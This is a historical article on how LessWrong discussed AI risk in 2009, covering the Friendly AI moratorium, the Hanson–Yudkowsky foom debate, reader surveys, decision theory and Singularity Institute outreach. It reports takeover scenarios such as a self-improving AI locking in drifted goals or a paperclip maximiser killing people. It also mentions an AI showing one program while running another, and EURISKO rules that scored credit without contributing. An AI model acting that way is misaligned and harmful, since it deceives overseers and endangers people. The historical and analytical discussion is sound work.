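# AI risk discussion on LessWrong in its first year, 2009

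## How LessWrong began, and why AI was kept off it until May 2009

LessWrong is a group blog about human rationality, meaning how people can form truer beliefs and make choices that better serve their aims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, founded it in February 2009. Since November 2006 he had been writing on Overcoming Bias, a blog on much the same themes whose other main author was Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Yudkowsky's posts from those years were moved to LessWrong as its initial content, so its archive contains posts older than the site. Readers of the new site could publish their own posts and vote on everyone else's. The score of each post or comment is its upvotes minus its downvotes.

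Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a nonprofit he had co-founded in 2000 that is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The Singularity is the hoped-for or feared moment when people create an intelligence greater than their own, after which change becomes hard to foresee. As a young man, Yudkowsky believed that it could not go wrong. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he described how he lost that belief and complained about other researchers who were trying to build AI with general, human-like abilities. He wrote that they worried a good deal about a rival getting there first, but the thought that their own machine might kill six billion people was not real to them in the same way. Their stock answer to talk of safety was that anyone who stopped to work on it would lose to projects that did not care about it.

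Yudkowsky wanted instead what he called Friendly AI, a powerful AI designed so that its goals stay good for humanity as it improves itself. The capital letter marks a technical term. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he had separated the question of whether people can create a mind equal to their own from whether doing so will benefit the world, and had tried to describe a design that would. By February 2009 he considered that text obsolete, and he told a reader to take nothing in it as his current view unless he said otherwise.

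### From a self-improving machine to Friendly AI

In December 2008 Yudkowsky set down what he did believe, as a bare list of positions, in *What I Think, If Not Why*. Together with a post he wrote the following February, it gives an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. A well-designed mind could do more than a human one with less data and less computation. A single project could therefore raise one, with a few programmers as teachers and, later, a large store of electronic data.
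2. At some point the AI becomes good enough at designing AI to improve itself. The improved version is better at finding the next improvement, and the process runs on until it nears the limits of the hardware.
3. If its builders understood it only shallowly, the early changes will raise its abilities while letting its goals drift. Once it is clever enough to guarantee its own changes, it will fix in place whatever goals it has by then.
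4. People cannot expect to win against something more powerful than they are that does not share their values. Goals that are nearly right may not help either, since leaving out one dimension of what people care about could destroy almost all the value of the future.
5. The builders must therefore solve the problem of goals beforehand, with a guarantee that holds through a billion self-modifications in a row. Testing cannot supply one.

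The second step is known as the intelligence explosion, after a phrase the mathematician I. J. Good used in 1965. People on Overcoming Bias also called it "foom". A bad outcome would end humanity or permanently ruin its future, and a danger of that kind is called an existential risk.

The fifth step leaves open which goals to give the AI. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, which he had named Coherent Extrapolated Volition in 2004, the AI would work out what people would want if they had thought their values through, look for where those wishes agree across the whole species, and replace its starting goals with the result. He admitted that readers kept missing this point, however often he made it. Yudkowsky thought an instruction such as "make people happy" would be inadequate, as would the programmers' own politics or philosophy.

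One commenter under the list disputed the second step. The commenter argued that a program that learns to tidy up loops in computer code can also tidy its own, but that this is one limited improvement and doesn't lead to others. Software tools had been doing this for decades. The commenter expected machines to gradually take over more of the work of improving machines, with human reviewers still checking the code even after they had stopped being necessary. Yudkowsky replied that he had made the same point himself, using the example of compilers that optimise their own code. He agreed that some self-improvement soon stops, but claimed that above a certain level of ability it would keep going.

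### Hanson's objection

Hanson doubted this too, for reasons drawn from economics, and he and Yudkowsky debated it on Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* collects their posts. Hanson opened on 12 November with a parable about tools. Some tools help people improve other tools, and when these chains of help form loops, a whole set of tools may improve together quite fast. In the parable, a company thinks it has found an exceptionally good loop. It plans to improve its inventions in secret, then burst out and dominate most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement do happen but usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had been large enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

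He accepted that machine intelligence would transform the world, perhaps very quickly, but he disputed that it would happen in one place. He argued that innovations come in many small pieces from many people, who sell them, copy them and build on one another's, so no single team gets far ahead of everyone else, even when progress speeds up greatly.

Yudkowsky replied that economic history was the wrong evidence to use, because the brains doing the inventing had stayed the same throughout it. An AI that rewrites itself improves the inventor, so each gain helps produce the next, and growth rates from a world without that feedback are a poor guide to a world with it. He also pointed to human evolution, in which a fairly modest change from an ape's brain produced a species far more powerful than any other ape.

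He argued that if a machine improves itself at all, people will probably find the process fast. A processor running at two billion cycles a second performs about 10^15 sequential steps in a week and about 10^19 in a century. A week and a century feel very different to a person, but these step counts are only four powers of ten apart. Nothing ties a machine's self-improvement to human timescales, so it would be something of a coincidence if the number of steps it needed fell within that narrow range. He added that his argument did not require the process to finish in a week, and that two years (about 10^17 steps) would be fast enough.

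Hanson commented that if the AI became visible after one of the two years, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that a single project might keep its secret that long, which would be difficult but not unprecedented. So they disagreed mainly about how concentrated the explosion would be, rather than how fast. A two-year explosion inside one closed laboratory would confirm Yudkowsky's fears, but a much faster one spread over thousands of firms would not.

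Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the remedy. Hanson thought many people would see an attempt to build an AI that takes over the world as an act of war against them, no matter how impartial the procedure for choosing its goals. Yudkowsky compared himself to someone who divides a pie equally, and thought it unfair to equate that person with someone who grabs the whole pie.

Neither persuaded the other, and with the evidence they had, neither probably could have. Hanson had measured growth rates, but he couldn't use them to answer the objection that the inventors had never changed. Yudkowsky had no working example of the loop he described. The closest example he discussed was EURISKO, a program from around 1980 that could revise its own rules of thumb but had eventually stopped making progress.

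### The moratorium and its reasons

By the start of 2009, a good part of Overcoming Bias was about the Singularity, and Yudkowsky had decided to stop writing about it. On 7 February he published "The Thing That I Protect", which explained why he had written so much about AI. He wrote that his cause was a future much better than the past, not AI itself. He feared for that future because the pattern of human values existed only in human brains, where something stronger could override it. He thought that building an AI from scratch, and doing it correctly, was dangerous but safer than the alternatives.

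Two days later, shortly before LessWrong opened, Yudkowsky announced in *...And Say No More Of It* (2009) that the site would begin with a two-month moratorium on discussing Friendly AI, the Singularity and the intelligence explosion. He had requested the moratorium himself.

Some of his reasons were practical. He had pushed the balance too far towards his own subject because material that had been building up for years was finally coming out, and he apologised to readers who had no interest in it. He also thought a site for a general audience might narrow and disappear if AI took over at the start. A stranger reason was that certain subjects tend to drive people crazy even when there is truth in them, and he named quantum mechanics, Gödel's theorem, consciousness and artificial intelligence as examples.

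Yudkowsky wrote most about how Friendly AI affected people's enthusiasm for the work leading up to it. Before anyone switches on a Friendly AI, someone has to work out the theory, and before that, someone has to recruit theorists. This takes a steady flow of money and mathematically gifted people with the right view of the mind. Handing out flyers about rationality is a much earlier step. A volunteer who thinks the flyers do good in themselves and might also help Friendly AI has an extra reason to hand them out, and so should be keener. His impression was that such people were less keen, because the preliminary work looked dull next to the thrill of finally building the AI.

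Another difficulty was that outsiders could do nothing for the research. Yudkowsky used an old story about a lawyer who spends an hour serving in a soup kitchen when an hour's fees would have paid for five helpers. The hour is inefficient, but it keeps the lawyer attached to the soup kitchen and more likely to give real money later. Friendly AI research had no comparable work for volunteers, whereas a rationality movement could offer plenty, such as letters to editors, campus events or a magazine.

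Yudkowsky was open about the recruitment plan behind this. He had spent years trying to launch a Singularity movement directly, but it "just wasn't getting traction". He now planned to produce rationalists first and then try to recruit some of them. For that to work, he would have to care about the rationalists for their own sake, including those who never joined, and keep the problems of the direct approach from spreading to the new community. In the long run, he wanted Friendly AI to be one cause among several on the site. Anyone who kept steering conversations towards a favourite cause could expect downvotes.

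It is difficult to say how far the diagnosis was right. Yudkowsky's only evidence that the idea of Friendly AI drained people's energy was his own experience of a movement that had failed to grow. He allowed for a simpler explanation, that people already respect rationality and are readier to hear about it. The post does not mention a third possibility, that people had heard the case about AI and found it weak.

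AI did come up to some extent in the comments. Richard Kennaway objected to the idea of finishing the theory before writing any code. He wrote that if he had concrete ideas for a strong AI, he would start programming and worry about Friendliness once something worked well enough to raise the question, since people had already written a great deal of AI theory with very little to show for it. Yudkowsky replied that the methods of a web start-up would not necessarily suit a machine that starts out less intelligent than its makers and ends up more intelligent, and that plenty of researchers had already tried writing something to see if it worked. Kennaway agreed, but said that the failure of one approach did not mean its opposite would succeed.

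Another reader doubted that anyone could serve an open purpose faithfully while also pursuing a hidden one, because the best choice for the first will seldom be the best for the second. Yudkowsky replied briefly, asking the reader to imagine people who reason imperfectly and consider when aiming straight at a goal makes them worse at reaching it. A third reader thought the Singularity movement already had too much traction. Yudkowsky said that only "mutant" versions of the idea had caught on, and that the institute might have to change its name some day, though nobody had come up with a good alternative. A newcomer who had been reading the blog for two months had come for the discussion of AI and begged him to bring it back.

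### Two months, or until the end of April

In the original post, Yudkowsky said he had talked too much about AI on Overcoming Bias and set a two-month moratorium on LessWrong, counted from the day the new site opened. On its About page, dated 23 February, he asked people to avoid the barred topics "until the end of April 2009", which matches the two months because LessWrong opened in the last days of February. A later summary on LessWrong's wiki mentions a two-month ban but refers only to Overcoming Bias, which wrongly suggests that the ban applied there.

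The wording of the ban changed slightly. The post of 9 February listed Friendly AI and the intelligence explosion as off limits. On the About page, Yudkowsky listed the Singularity and artificial general intelligence, the usual term for AI with the broad competence of a human, and said the ban was meant to prevent "topic drift" while the community established itself. The ban's exact scope was still unclear, and one reader asked whether it covered Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory that LessWrong's regulars usually described using a superhumanly good predictor named Omega.

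Users applied the rule to each other, as a thread in March shows. The thread was a closet survey in which people admitted to beliefs that most of the site would reject, and one commenter's list was nearly all about AI. He thought an AI that only answers questions was possible and believed that Yudkowsky did not. He also thought that the final theory of AI would rest on large-scale statistics and memorisation, with hardly any role for logic, and that simulating a whole brain would not succeed. One user corrected him, saying that Yudkowsky's objection to a question-answering AI was more that it did not solve the problem of Friendliness. Another asked why he considered such reasonable opinions crazy enough for the survey. Then someone thanked him for his disagreement and told him that these topics had to wait until May and that the thread should go no further.

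The discussion continued briefly, mostly about the rule against discussing AI. One commenter quoted the About page, and another suggested a sister site for AI running on the same software. Anna Salamon, who worked at the institute, thought the idea worth considering because LessWrong could then stay a separate community for rationality even after May. Others preferred topic labels that readers could switch off, or wanted the ban loosened so that people could use AI as an example in posts about other subjects.

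All of these comments are still there, including the offending list. A commenter close to the institute wrote in late 2010 that Yudkowsky had asked people not to discuss AI in the site's early days but had not used his power to delete to enforce this. The moratorium seems to have been a request that users enforced on one another with reminders and, potentially, votes. Users also joked about it. The wiki has an entry for the nickname *Topic that must not be named*, which lists a companion phrase for SIAI, "The Institute that Must Not be Named". SIAI was named on the site by April, when its call for volunteers appeared there. The ban expired at the end of that month, and a post marked its end.

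### What could still be said in March

Yudkowsky kept to his own rule and wrote that spring about how to teach rationality and organise people around it, in a series he later indexed as *The Craft and the Community*. But two posts from March bear directly on AI risk as a cause.

The first concerns a way of dismissing large claims. In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal argued that even a slim chance of eternal reward makes belief in God the better bet, and many people are now reminded of this wager whenever someone mentions a gamble with an enormous prize. Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Pascal's wager fallacy fallacy*, argued that they had misremembered what was wrong with it. In his view, the wager fails because Pascal's God is one of countless possible gods, so the probability is minute, and because another god might punish exactly what this one rewards, so the prizes cancel out, rather than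 because the prize is large. His examples were cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later, and the possibility that physics permits an infinite future. He argued that in both cases the chance of success was large enough to deserve attention.

Yudkowsky left AI out of the March post, but its argument is easy to apply to AI. The case for working on Friendly AI also multiplies a probability by a vast stake, the whole future of humanity, so people may dismiss it too as a Pascal's wager. If the chance of disaster is one in ten, that comparison is wrong, and working on Friendly AI is more like insuring a house. If the chance is one in a trillion, the comparison is fair. Yudkowsky knew the danger of acting on such tiny probabilities, having written in 2007 about a mugger who extracts money by promising unimaginably large rewards at unimaginably small odds. The March post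 therefore removes a bad reason for ignoring AI risk but gives no good reason to think the risk is high. The case for a high risk depended on the argument about self-improvement, which nobody could pursue on LessWrong until May.

The second post, *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* (2009), restates the February recruitment plan for everyone else. Yudkowsky wrote that many causes, such as atheism and the legalisation of marijuana, gain when people reason better, because seeing their point takes slightly more rationality than usual. His own institute was an extreme case. After years of getting bogged down, he had in frustration set out to create rationalists. He proposed that such causes share the work, with each spreading some rationality alongside its main activity. Each would lose some of the people it trained and gain some trained by other causes. For this to work, supporters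 would have to be able to stop talking about their own cause for a while, even if they believed it was the best in the world.

Yudkowsky's argument for this restraint was practical. He argued that telling people a project is the best use of their money motivates them hardly more than telling them it is a good one, and requires far more proof. It also prompts them to compare charities, which may leave them less inclined to give to any. He did think that AI risk mattered more than other causes, but he advised people with such beliefs to keep them to themselves in most places.

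The bargain depended on other causes joining the site. Some years later, in an exchange in the comments on *...And Say No More Of It*, one reader argued that LessWrong ought to separate from the institute. Another suggested recruiting other causes to the site instead, and wondered why none had come even though Yudkowsky had repeatedly said they would be welcome.

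## The return of AI and existential risk, May to August 2009

The moratorium ended on 30 April, and AI returned slowly to the site's front page. The following counts, taken from the LessWrong Wiki's chronological list of the year's posts, include posts whose titles contain "AI", "existential risk", "foom" or any form of "Singularity", or name the institute. Only one of the roughly 290 posts published by the end of April qualifies, Anna Salamon's call for SIAI volunteers. Ten of the roughly 240 posts from May to August qualify, and six more do from September to December.

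The rule is crude. Also counting titles that mention robots, machine learning or named AI programs raises the figures to three before May and thirteen from May to August. Both counts miss posts whose titles don't reveal their subject. The wiki's list has no dates, so the periods have to be separated using the monthly open threads. GreaterWrong, another site for reading the same archive, shows nine posts from parts of that summer that the wiki omits, though none has a title about AI. Even on the broader count, only about one title in twenty concerned the subject.

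In May, Yvain, the pen name of Scott Alexander, reported on 166 respondents in *Survey Results* (2009). Of the 114 with an opinion about the Singularity, 85 preferred Yudkowsky's version and 29 preferred Hanson's. They were hardly neutral judges, since the average respondent had followed the two blogs for over a year and had read slightly more of Yudkowsky than of Hanson. The median date for the Singularity was 2067. The mean was 9899, which Yvain blamed on one person who had answered 100,000. One such answer would raise the mean of a hundred answers by only about a thousand years, so either very few people gave a date or several gave very distant ones.

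Yvain also asked for the probability of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe that killed more than 90% of humanity. The median answer was 80% and the mean 73%. He seems to have also asked which existential risk was the most severe, because one commenter was puzzled that a respondent had picked asteroids but gave only a 70% chance of getting through the century. Yvain didn't publish a tally for that question, so we can't tell from his write-up how much of the pessimism was about AI.

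### "The mind-killer"

In early May the user ciphergoth (2009) asked in *The mind-killer* why there was so little discussion of existential risk on a site with so many worried readers. The title is the site's nickname for politics. ciphergoth guessed that few readers would put humanity's chance of surviving the next hundred years above 95%, and that plenty would put it below 50%. If so, ciphergoth argued, anyone who places real value on future generations must regard reducing existential risk as the best contribution they can make.

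ciphergoth gave three reasons for the silence. Until the day before, the site had barred talk of artificial general intelligence. Many readers had also said outright that they were not concerned about their contribution to humanity. The remaining reason, and the one the post dwells on, was politics. Almost anything people can do about existential risk involves changing the decisions of officials, businesses or large numbers of other people, and everyone had sat through too many political arguments online. ciphergoth thought that if rationalists could not do better, their project came down to getting out of bed in the morning, solving a superintelligence's puzzles in the afternoon and finding someone to sleep with in the evening.

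Several replies addressed the argument's quick move from the size of the danger to the best use of one reader's time. Hal Finney, a cryptographer, wrote that if every farmer quit farming to study AI, everyone would starve. He argued that a programmer who handles billing for health insurers helps keep society running, and that a richer society can pay for specialists in risk. He also thought that hardly anyone could change political decisions and that most people followed politics as entertainment.

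Nobody had proposed that all the farmers switch. Another commenter estimated that perhaps a few hundred people worked seriously on existential risk, so one more careful person, or one more donor, could make a large difference. Finney's point about the billing software still supports earning money and giving some of it away. But this assumes that wealth helps the people who guard against risks more than the people who create them, and one reader saw no obvious reason why it should. Another recalled Yudkowsky's joke that the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months.

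A harder objection was that people who try to reduce a risk may fail or make it worse. The user mattnewport listed policies that he thought had failed to prevent what they were meant to prevent, including alcohol and drug prohibition and bank regulation. His opponent answered that governments reward the appearance of action, and that small groups had done good without them. He gave the examples of Francis Bacon, who spread the scientific method, and Louis Pasteur, who spread the germ theory of disease. mattnewport did not reject this hope, but he saw "a sobering lack of evidence" for it. His argument was stronger, because Bacon and Pasteur were chosen after they had succeeded, and a fair test would also include well-meaning groups that achieved nothing or did harm.

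AI came into the thread after one reader put humanity's chance of survival above 95%, because few disasters would kill everyone and the survivors could rebuild. Someone replied that most threats are not intelligent, so a plague wouldn't search for the last people on a remote island, but an AI with the wrong goals might. Another reader pointed out that humans are intelligent and not particularly friendly to fieldmice, yet fieldmice are not extinct. The answer was that humans pursue their goals rather feebly, while a machine that pushed almost any goal to its limit would leave no fieldmice alive unless the goal mentioned them.

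One sceptic doubted that intelligence alone would win a war. He suggested that the stock example, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, would do better to leave for the asteroid belt than to fight people and risk losing. Readers voted this down, and he asked them, reasonably, what probability they gave to any outcome short of annihilation. But his argument holds only while the AI might lose, and it gives no reason why an AI that had grown strong on the asteroids would leave the Earth alone.

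A newcomer called byrnema had a harder time. She wrote that an AI much more intelligent than people would love them more truly than people love a fieldmouse. Regulars told her that Yudkowsky had already answered this and sent her to his posts on Overcoming Bias, of which she counted 661. Salamon told her that declaring a position on such a question was a little like telling a physicist how atoms hold together without knowing any physics. byrnema later complained that they had used authority and shame instead of identifying her mistake. Vladimir Nesov, a regular, then offered the paperclip machine as a counterexample, since it is intelligent and loves nobody. Someone proposed a wiki page on the main arguments, with some threads open only to people who had read it. Within days of the ban's end, the regulars were treating a good part of the subject as settled.

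### Three arguments from June

cousin_it, a user in Russia, proposed on 11 June in *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) that readers rebuild the program Yudkowsky had discussed in his debate with Hanson. Its inventor, Douglas Lenat of Stanford University, had earlier written a program called AM that learned by making discoveries. According to Lenat, in *EURISKO*, AM apparently failed in the end because it could not find powerful new heuristics, or rules of thumb, for the new fields it opened up. His remedy was to make heuristics themselves one more field to explore, and EURISKO was the result. Its best-known success was at a war game called Traveller, where Lenat won tournaments with fleets that the program had helped to design.

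cousin_it's complaint was that nobody had ever reproduced these results. For all anyone knew, EURISKO was another Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner. Programmers in 2009 had tools that did not exist in 1980, and could find out.

Yudkowsky opposed reimplementing EURISKO. He thought this approach led to general AI but not to Friendly AI, and he was glad that Lenat had not released the code. His position follows from his earlier worry that an AI's goals would drift as it improved itself. One commenter suggested that writing up the problems of safe self-modification would give bright young people something better to work on. Another bet that later research had already absorbed whatever EURISKO contained, and that only the mystery kept people interested.

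If that bet was right, rebuilding the program was harmless, though rather pointless as AI research. It would still have tested a claim that people on both sides of the foom debate had used. If a second EURISKO had stalled like the first, that would have been slight evidence for Hanson's view that loops of improvement usually run out. Another detail in the thread fits Yudkowsky's view better. Some of the program's rules had reportedly evolved to get credit for what other rules had found, so they scored well without contributing the discoveries, a small example of a system improving at the wrong thing. A later commenter added that Lenat's code for AM, and possibly for EURISKO, had turned up in public archives.

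The user rwallace argued from the opposite direction in *Why safety is not safe*, posted on 14 June 2009. It opens with a story set exactly a thousand years later, in which a librarian travels by horse and cart through a world that ran out of oil long ago and where most people think the moon landing is a legend. rwallace warned that standing still is also dangerous, because a civilisation that holds technology back out of caution keeps using up its resources and may lose the means to advance. On this view, anyone who wants to slow down AI for safety has to consider that danger too.

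The best answer to rwallace depends on whether the librarian's world could recover. A reader in the May thread had observed that people with stone-age tools once developed an advanced society over some tens of thousands of years. If people could do it again, the collapse would be a terrible delay, but extinction would be far worse because it is permanent. The empty oil wells support rwallace's argument, since a second industrial revolution would have to start without the easily extracted fuel of the first. But a story cannot establish how likely stagnation is compared with a disaster caused by AI, and a decision to slow down or speed up depends on that comparison.

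A day later another user, Roko, proposed a way to reduce the danger without requiring anyone to slow down. "Intelligence enhancement as existential risk mitigation" argued that smarter people would be better at avoiding catastrophe. It has 244 comments on GreaterWrong, more than any other post between 27 May and 18 June except a thread in which readers tried to list everything they valued. The next day a user called taw asked what people could already do to enhance their minds, and on 18 June Roko returned to the subject with an article from *The Atlantic*.

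Yudkowsky's joke about the IQ needed to destroy the world implies that raising everyone's IQ by a point would be as dangerous as lowering that threshold by a point, because the same people would become able to do it. Enhancing intelligence therefore reduces the danger only if it improves foresight and caution more than the ability to build dangerous things. There is some reason to think it might do so for AI, since by Yudkowsky's account the theory of Friendliness was short of gifted people. But enhancement would also speed up researchers who were building AI without that theory, and nobody knew which effect would be larger.

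### Aaronson and Yudkowsky

In August Yudkowsky recorded a video conversation about AI and quantum mechanics with someone outside his own circle, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then at MIT. Aaronson had already explained why he doubted that human-level AI was near in *The Singularity Is Far*, a blog post about the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who forecast a Singularity around 2045. People in Aaronson's field can often state a problem precisely and still have no idea how to solve it, so they learn to look for easier questions that must be answered first. He saw many such questions between current research and human-level AI. Forced to guess, he expected "many more centuries or millennia" of work, while allowing for surprises.

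Yudkowsky had replied under that post that he didn't trust Kurzweil's curves either, because nobody can predict when a fundamental breakthrough will come. But he thought Aaronson was mistaking his own ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. He compared AI to powered flight, which he said had looked fifty years off or impossible both when it was a hundred years away and when it was five.

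Aaronson and Yudkowsky discussed the same points in the video. Aaronson knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but said his uncertainty about the date was "in the exponent", meaning that he could not name the right power of ten. He thought it could plausibly take thousands of years, and repeated this when Yudkowsky was incredulous.

Aaronson also objected to the idea that a handful of people would build Friendly AI in a basement, saying that science does not usually advance that way. Yudkowsky asked why, if programmers could give a machine one stable value, Aaronson assumed that other values would get in beyond their control. Aaronson answered that humans work like that. In his earlier post he had also doubted that a superintelligence would be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given time. He therefore expected something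 more like a human who thinks ten thousand times faster, though even that mind could do a year's human thinking in under an hour.

Some readers commenting on Aaronson's 17 August blog post, *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, mocked Yudkowsky. Aaronson defended him, writing that if the Singularity were near, and if people could now predictably affect how it turned out, the sensible response would be to become obsessed with it, as Yudkowsky had. But Aaronson thought both conditions were far less well established than Yudkowsky did.

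In December 2023 Aaronson, in *On being wrong about AI*, conceded that he should have taken more seriously the possibility of AI transforming civilisation within a decade. He had demanded evidence only from people who expected a dramatic change, and had treated his own ignorance as grounds for forecasting that little would change. Yudkowsky had told him much the same before they recorded their conversation. Aaronson also pointed out that Yudkowsky had expected someone to discover a revolutionary "key" to AI, whereas the advance came from making neural networks larger. In his old comment Yudkowsky did refer to "AI's key", and he predicted that Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power, would be useless for predicting when AI would arrive. He was right that nobody had grounds to be confident that AI was far off, but wrong about how the advance would come.

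### Decision theory for a machine that can rewrite itself

About a dozen posts in July and August were about decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Few of their titles mention AI, but the subject mattered to Yudkowsky because he wanted an AI to keep its goals when it modified itself. An AI that finds a fault in its own method of choosing has a reason to change that method, and the standard method has such a fault.

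Newcomb's problem brings it out. Omega, the superhumanly good predictor, offers a player an open box with $1,000 in it and a closed box. If Omega has predicted that the player will take only the closed box, it has put $1 million inside; otherwise it has left the box empty. Under causal decision theory an agent picks the act with the best effects. Nothing the player does now can change what is in the closed box, so taking both always brings an extra $1,000. Yet if Omega predicts correctly with probability p, the average winnings are:

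- closed box only: $1,000,000 × p
- both boxes: $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − p)

Taking only the closed box pays better on average whenever p is above 0.5005.

Suppose an AI that follows causal decision theory learns on Monday that Omega will scan it on Tuesday and offer it the boxes on Wednesday. If the AI rewrites itself on Monday to take only the closed box, this will cause Omega to put the million inside. Under causal decision theory, then, the AI should rewrite itself to stop following that theory. Anyone who had proved the original AI safe would need a new proof for the rewritten one.

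Yudkowsky's alternative was timeless decision theory. An agent using it chooses as though it were setting the result of a calculation everywhere that calculation is run, including inside Omega's prediction. The agent takes only the closed box and has no reason to rewrite itself first. In July he posted a list of problems he could not solve with the theory.

One hard case was counterfactual mugging, a puzzle that Nesov had posted in March. Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads it pays $10,000, but only to someone who would have handed over $100 on tails. The coin lands tails and Omega asks for the $100. Paying now only loses money, although before the toss a policy of paying was worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. An AI that expected such offers would have reason to modify itself to pay. In Yvain's survey, 53 of the 124 people who answered said they would pay. In August Wei Dai, a cryptographer,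 suggested what is called updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses its policy as if it had not yet seen how the coin fell.

Unlike Omega, two AIs with different goals might really meet, and each might be able to predict the other. The standard model for this is the prisoner's dilemma. In one version, each AI gets 2 units of what it wants if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 2. Yvain had also asked about this dilemma. Of 133 respondents, 72% said they would cooperate with another LessWrong reader, but only 42% of 126 said they would cooperate with a robot that loved paperclips.

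Yudkowsky had suggested that AIs could escape the dilemma if they knew each other's source code, since each could then check that the other would cooperate. But an AI can display one program and run another. Tim Freeman had proposed a remedy in which the two AIs watch together while a new machine is built to run the program that the first AI claims to have. The first AI then gives the new machine everything it owns and shuts down.

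Wei Dai's "An Alternative Approach to AI Cooperation", which GreaterWrong dates to 31 July, argued that two AIs able to supervise that construction could also build a single machine to run a program they both accepted, hand it all their resources, and shut down. Dai considered this as plausible as sharing source code because it needed the same technology, and he conjectured that any cooperation possible by one method was possible by the other.

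The joint machine faces no dilemma, because nobody is left to defect. With the numbers above, it can choose 2 units for each side. But the AIs still have to agree on its program, and each would accept any program that gave it more than the 1 unit it could expect from mutual defection. A program might give the first AI 3 units and the second nothing a quarter of the time, and give each of them 2 units otherwise. The first would then average 2.25 units and the second 1.5. Both would gain from the merger, but they would prefer different programs, so the problem of trust has become one of bargaining. Other posts that July, by Wei Dai and cousin_it, were about fair division.

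Wei Dai's post drew only 25 comments, but it bears on Hanson's expectation that no single project would get far ahead. If machines can merge more easily than people can form alliances, a world that starts with thousands of competing AIs could still end up with just one. People cannot prove their intentions by showing their source code, so they might be left out of any agreement to merge.

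## The Singularity Institute's recruiting, conference and fundraising on the site

In 2009 the Singularity Institute also asked LessWrong's readers to volunteer in April, attend its conference in August, and give time and money in December.

### Volunteers for the summer

Anna Salamon's *SIAI call for skilled volunteers* appeared in April, while the moratorium was still in force. She noted that the post had a special exemption because it was urgent, but did not say who had granted the exemption.

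The institute wanted people to spend the summer in the San Francisco Bay Area, with some chance of staying on. They had to be capable, rational and interested in reducing existential risk. Beyond that, almost any unusual skill would do, from brilliance at mathematics to getting mundane jobs done without supervision. Volunteers might improve forecasts about AI, test ways of teaching rationality, or write academic papers on questions with little literature, such as how fast an AI would take off and what share of the goals a machine might easily acquire would be foreign to human values.

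One reader asked what the hurry was. The reader had once tried to volunteer for Yudkowsky, which had ended badly for outside reasons, and thought the institute had produced nothing useful in the five years since Coherent Extrapolated Volition. The answer was that students would soon be free for the summer and the institute might take some as interns. This was a real but mild reason, since waiting for May would have meant a delay of a month at most. In March, users had cut short a conversation about AI because it had to wait until May, so the exemption did favour the institute.

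### A conference for two audiences

The Singularity Summit was the institute's annual public conference. In *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009*, posted in July, McCabe (2009) circulated the press release for the fourth summit, to be held in New York on 3 and 4 October. The release advertised a chance to "network with strategic business leaders". It mentioned risk only in its description of the institute as a nonprofit that studied the benefits and risks of advanced technologies.

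Yudkowsky (2009), in *Singularity Summit 2009 (quick post)*, advertised the same event differently on 16 August. He picked out three speakers for rationalists: Hanson, the philosopher David Chalmers, and Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* he ranked among the few masterly works of reductionism. He listed Kurzweil last, among "the usual suspects", with the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky wrote that the organisers were "really trying to raise the intellectual level this year", which one reader took for sarcasm.

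He posted in a hurry because early registration closed four days later. Bloggers could also get a discount by advertising the event. One reader asked whether he would really get $50 off for putting a banner on a blog that only his mother and perhaps a few others still read.

Chalmers was a surprising recommendation. On Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky had attacked Chalmers's well-known argument that there could conceivably be zombies, beings physically identical to people but with no consciousness. In the comments, Yudkowsky called him one of the greatest philosophers of the time, "even if he is insane". When asked how he could think both, Yudkowsky answered that someone who gets nine steps out of ten right is much more interesting to read than someone who goes wrong at the second.

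Several readers wanted the talks online quickly, because the previous year's videos had taken months to appear. Kaj Sotala suggested a live webcast with a chat room. Aleksei Riikonen disagreed, arguing that the Summit existed to impress clever outsiders, such as chief executives who had never encountered these ideas, and that they might dislike being filmed. He saw webcasts as a luxury for insiders, who had already read the material online. Sotala replied that people put more into a community when they feel attached to it, and that the cameras could film only the speeches. He had a point about attachment, since the institute would ask those insiders for money before the end of the year.

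Salamon used the thread to promote a readers' meetup during the Summit. Anyone could come, with or without a Summit ticket. She offered to help people share cars and hotel rooms, and suggested that they bring friends they hoped to interest in the community. By then one reader had started regular discussion meetings in New York, which grew out of occasional gatherings held since Hanson visited in April.

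### The talks on AI risk

More than 800 people attended the summit, according to a press report in *Singularity Summit 2009*, Andy Ross's collection of press reports and the programme. Many of the thirty or so sessions had little to do with danger, including talks on quantum computing, DNA, electric cars and longevity. Thiel asked the audience which of seven scenarios worried them most. The scenarios included robots killing everyone and the Singularity taking too long to happen.

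The science blogger Razib Khan (2009) reported in *Singularity Summit 2009* that Itamar Arel, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, expected artificial general intelligence in perhaps ten years. When Arel asked for a show of hands, most of the audience disagreed with him.

Salamon opened the conference with a talk on shaping the intelligence explosion. According to *Popular Science*, she argued that AI more intelligent than people was inevitable, and dangerous because machines with different goals could end up competing with people for resources. She said builders therefore had to start early on making the machines' basic design serve human ends. *Reason* magazine's reporter understood her to mean that nobody could control an intelligence explosion once it had started. Khan, who knew her and the institute's work, was not very surprised by the talk and thought she had hurried the end.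 *The New Atlantis*, a journal sceptical of such hopes, covered the event live and called her speech a fairly standard account of "promise and peril".

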